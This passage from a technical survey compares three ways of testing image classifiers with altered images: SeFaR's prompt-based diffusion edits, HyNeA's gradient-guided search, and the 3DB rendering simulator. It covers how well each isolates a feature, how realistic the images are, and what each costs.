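Mozumder and colleagues' definition requires an edited image to differ from the original only in the chosen feature. They ask for this in the prompt, but the only check they published is whether the precondition still holds. They used separately trained classifiers to check the driving images and those from an experimental NASA rover on Earth, and a VLM to check the Mars images. On average, 93.4% of the edited images passed.

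A changed background could also alter the lane markings or the light on the road without violating the precondition. The VLM doesn't check for such changes, because its prompt is about differences in the chosen feature. A vehicle could turn green and also move slightly closer, and SeFaR would still record a colour fault.

Changing the whole background made 90.3% of the leftmost-lane tests fail, while changing the lighting and the traffic light pole together made only 51.3% fail. The published checks don't show whether other background features account for the difference or the broader edits also changed something outside the background.

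For the green-light requirement, 84.3% of the images with a changed background passed the precondition check. Even if every image that didn't pass led to a test failure, 48% of the tests would still be failures on images that passed. Mozumder and colleagues looked at some of the rejected images and concluded that the classifiers had been too strict. But they also mention that the green light was not always clearly visible in the starting image, and a car that doesn't accelerate when the light is hard to see may be behaving sensibly.

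The colour result is more convincing. The same editor repainted vehicles green and blue with similar instructions, yet green caused more than three times as many failures. Damage that the editor does to every picture cannot explain that difference. A tester could measure such damage directly by having the editor repaint a vehicle in its existing colour. This control would be similar to the noise-only pairs for StyleGAN.

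SeFaR's tree makes a feature hierarchy explicit. "Background" is clearly a broad feature, whereas a StyleGAN channel has no label, so someone has to inspect images to find out whether it changes age or only wrinkles. But the tree organises only the tester's requests, and the editor may link features that the tree separates. If green vehicles in the editor's training images were often army trucks, a request for green might also change the vehicle's shape. The tree also limits the search. The placeholder can add a colour, but if the tree has no branch for the vehicle in front, testers can't use the placeholder to find out whether that vehicle matters.

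Another advantage of a style channel is that a tester can control the size of the change, for example by using half a step or searching for the smallest step that changes a prediction. The prompt "Make the vehicle green" has no such scale, and using it ten times can produce ten different greens. Sliders for diffusion models provide some of this control. *All-in-One Slider for Attribute Manipulation in Diffusion Models* (2025) presents adjustable controls for smiling, makeup, hats and age, but notes that entanglement is a greater challenge when several attributes change together.

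### Searching for a failure with HyNeA

*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) presents HyNeA, which doesn't need a prompt for the edit or a list of features. HyNeA first generates an image from noise and records the classifier's prediction. It then attaches a trainable copy to the diffusion model, as ControlNet does, and uses the prediction as the control signal.

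ControlNet learns from a large set of paired examples. HyNeA instead trains the copy anew for every test image, to make this sum as small as possible:

loss = ‖x′ − x‖ + CE(F(x′), t)

The first term measures the pixel difference between the new image x′ and the original. The second term is the cross-entropy, which is large when the classifier F assigns low probability to the chosen wrong answer t. Backpropagation runs from the classifier through all the denoising steps, so the tester needs access to the classifier's gradients. The search ends once the prediction changes.

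Weissl and colleagues compared HyNeA with Mimicry and with GIFTbench, the diffusion version of the search in Maryam and colleagues' benchmark. They used three classifiers on ten ImageNet classes, and a single classifier for all of CelebA's 40 attributes, of which they tested ten. GIFTbench covered only two of the ImageNet classes. An escape here means that the classifier's final answer was neither of its original top two classes.

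| | HyNeA | Mimicry | GIFTbench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: prediction changed | 100% | 82–95% | 100% |
| ImageNet: escapes | 0% | 12–52% | 75–84% |
| ImageNet: people saw the original class | 79% | 29% | 46% |
| ImageNet: realism, from 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| ImageNet: seconds per test | 64–98 | 109–121 | 190–213 |
| CelebA: target prediction changed | 100% | 1% | 47% |
| CelebA: other predictions changed | 11% | 1% | 8% |
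| CelebA: seconds per test | 221 | 52 | 1,217 |

People clearly preferred HyNeA's ImageNet pictures, but the study had only 20 participants and 20 HyNeA images. The method also needed only 17 to 25 classifier runs per image on average, compared with about 2,500 for Mimicry. Each run takes a lot of computation, however, because HyNeA backpropagates through the whole diffusion process.

The 11% figure is the closest the study comes to measuring side effects. When HyNeA reversed the prediction for one attribute, about four of the other 39 predictions changed too. Mimicry's figure was 1%, but it almost never changed the target, so the lower figure doesn't mean it had better control. The measure also relies on the classifier under test, so some of the four changes may be the classifier's mistakes on features that look the same as before.

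The 100% figure for CelebA also needs caution. HyNeA can change the classifier's answer from "glasses" to "no glasses" by removing the glasses, in which case the new answer is correct. Only the penalty on pixel differences discourages this, and the human study did not include faces. HyNeA is closer to Mimicry than to Detect because it finds a small change that affects the prediction, but the tester still has to work out which feature changed. The comparison did not include Detect.

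### Changing one parameter in a simulator

In a simulator, the tester can change an object's position without changing its colour, because the simulator stores them as separate numbers. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) presents a testing tool that works this way. The tester supplies 3D models of objects and surroundings and chooses which properties may vary, such as the object's orientation, the camera or the background. The program Blender then renders the images for the classifier.

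Leclerc and colleagues used it to test an ImageNet classifier on a coffee mug. The classifier did worse when the inside of the mug was visible, and they suspected that it relied on the coffee inside. They wrote a control that fills the mug with any mixture of water, milk and coffee, and changed the liquid while keeping the viewpoint fixed. The prediction stayed the same for all the liquids in only 20.7% of the views. With coffee, the classifier was most likely to predict "coffee mug", while other mixtures shifted its predictions towards labels such as "bucket" and "pill bottle". One person went from the suspicion to this result in less than a day.

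A simulator can also produce combinations that hardly exist in photographs, such as a zebra-striped hammer. A generator trained on photographs probably had no such examples in its training data. Leclerc and colleagues covered teapots, hammers and other objects with textures such as zebra or crocodile skin. Among images that the classifier had originally got right, accuracy fell by 90% to 95%, and the predictions usually matched the texture.

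Even in a simulator, one parameter can change several visible features. 3DB lights each object with the surroundings it is placed in, so a new background also changes the highlights and shading on the object. Average accuracy was five times lower on the "gray pier" background than on "factory yard", and some of that gap may come from the lighting. The tester can separate the effects of lighting and backdrop by keeping the lighting fixed and replacing only the backdrop, which is much harder with a learned generator.

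The main drawbacks of this control are limited realism and range. On plain white backgrounds, the classifier recognised the rendered bowl in 17.5% of images, compared with 84% for photographs of bowls. For the mug, the figures were 13.4% and 42%. A single 3D mug may be unusual, but low accuracy on such simple images makes it harder to apply the coffee result to photographs of mugs.

To check the realism directly, Leclerc and colleagues recreated rendered scenes in a real room. For each object, they chose five scenes that the classifier had got right and five that it had got wrong, then photographed the real object in the same positions. The classifier's success or failure was the same on the photograph and the rendering in 85% of cases, compared with the 50% expected if it had got every photograph right. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as the hammer and drill than for simpler ones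 such as the bowl, possibly because reflections on metal are hard to reproduce.

The experiments covered 16 of ImageNet's thousand classes, because every object needs a 3D model. For a glasses detector, the tester would need digital faces with realistic skin and hair, and enough of them to represent the people who pass the camera. Someone also has to program each property that can vary. Leclerc and colleagues had to think of the coffee before they could test it, whereas a search through style channels might find a feature nobody had suspected.

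### Comparing the three approaches

In the table, M marks entries based on measurement, and A marks entries based on argument, including inferences from a method's design. The measurements come from studies that used different classifiers and images, so they can't be used to rank the three approaches.

| | Style channels | Diffusion edits | Simulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation of one feature | Fewer side effects than older StyleGAN edits on three face attributes (M); each useful channel still relates to two or three attributes on average (M) | SeFaR preserved the precondition in 93.4% of edits (M); HyNeA changed 11% of the other attribute predictions (M) | Parameters change separately by construction (A); one parameter can still affect several visible features (A) |
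| Realism | Convincing portraits, but large steps can cause artefacts (A, from example pictures) | 0.75 out of 1 for HyNeA on ImageNet (M) | Same success or failure as on matching photographs in 85% of cases (M) |
| Range of domains | Usually one kind of subject per generator (A); StyleGAN-XL covers ImageNet, but its side effects are unmeasured (A) | Tests on faces, ImageNet classes, roads and Mars terrain (M) | Tests on 16 kinds of object (M); each new object needs a 3D model (A) |
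| Cost | 1 to 4 seconds per test with Detect, or up to 10 if screening is extra (M) | 64 to 221 seconds per test with HyNeA, depending on the task (M) | Less than a day's work for the coffee experiment (M); 3D models are probably the main expense (A) |
| Need for named features | None before the search, but someone must name the change afterwards (A) | Broad features for SeFaR, none for HyNeA (A) | Every property that varies (A) |
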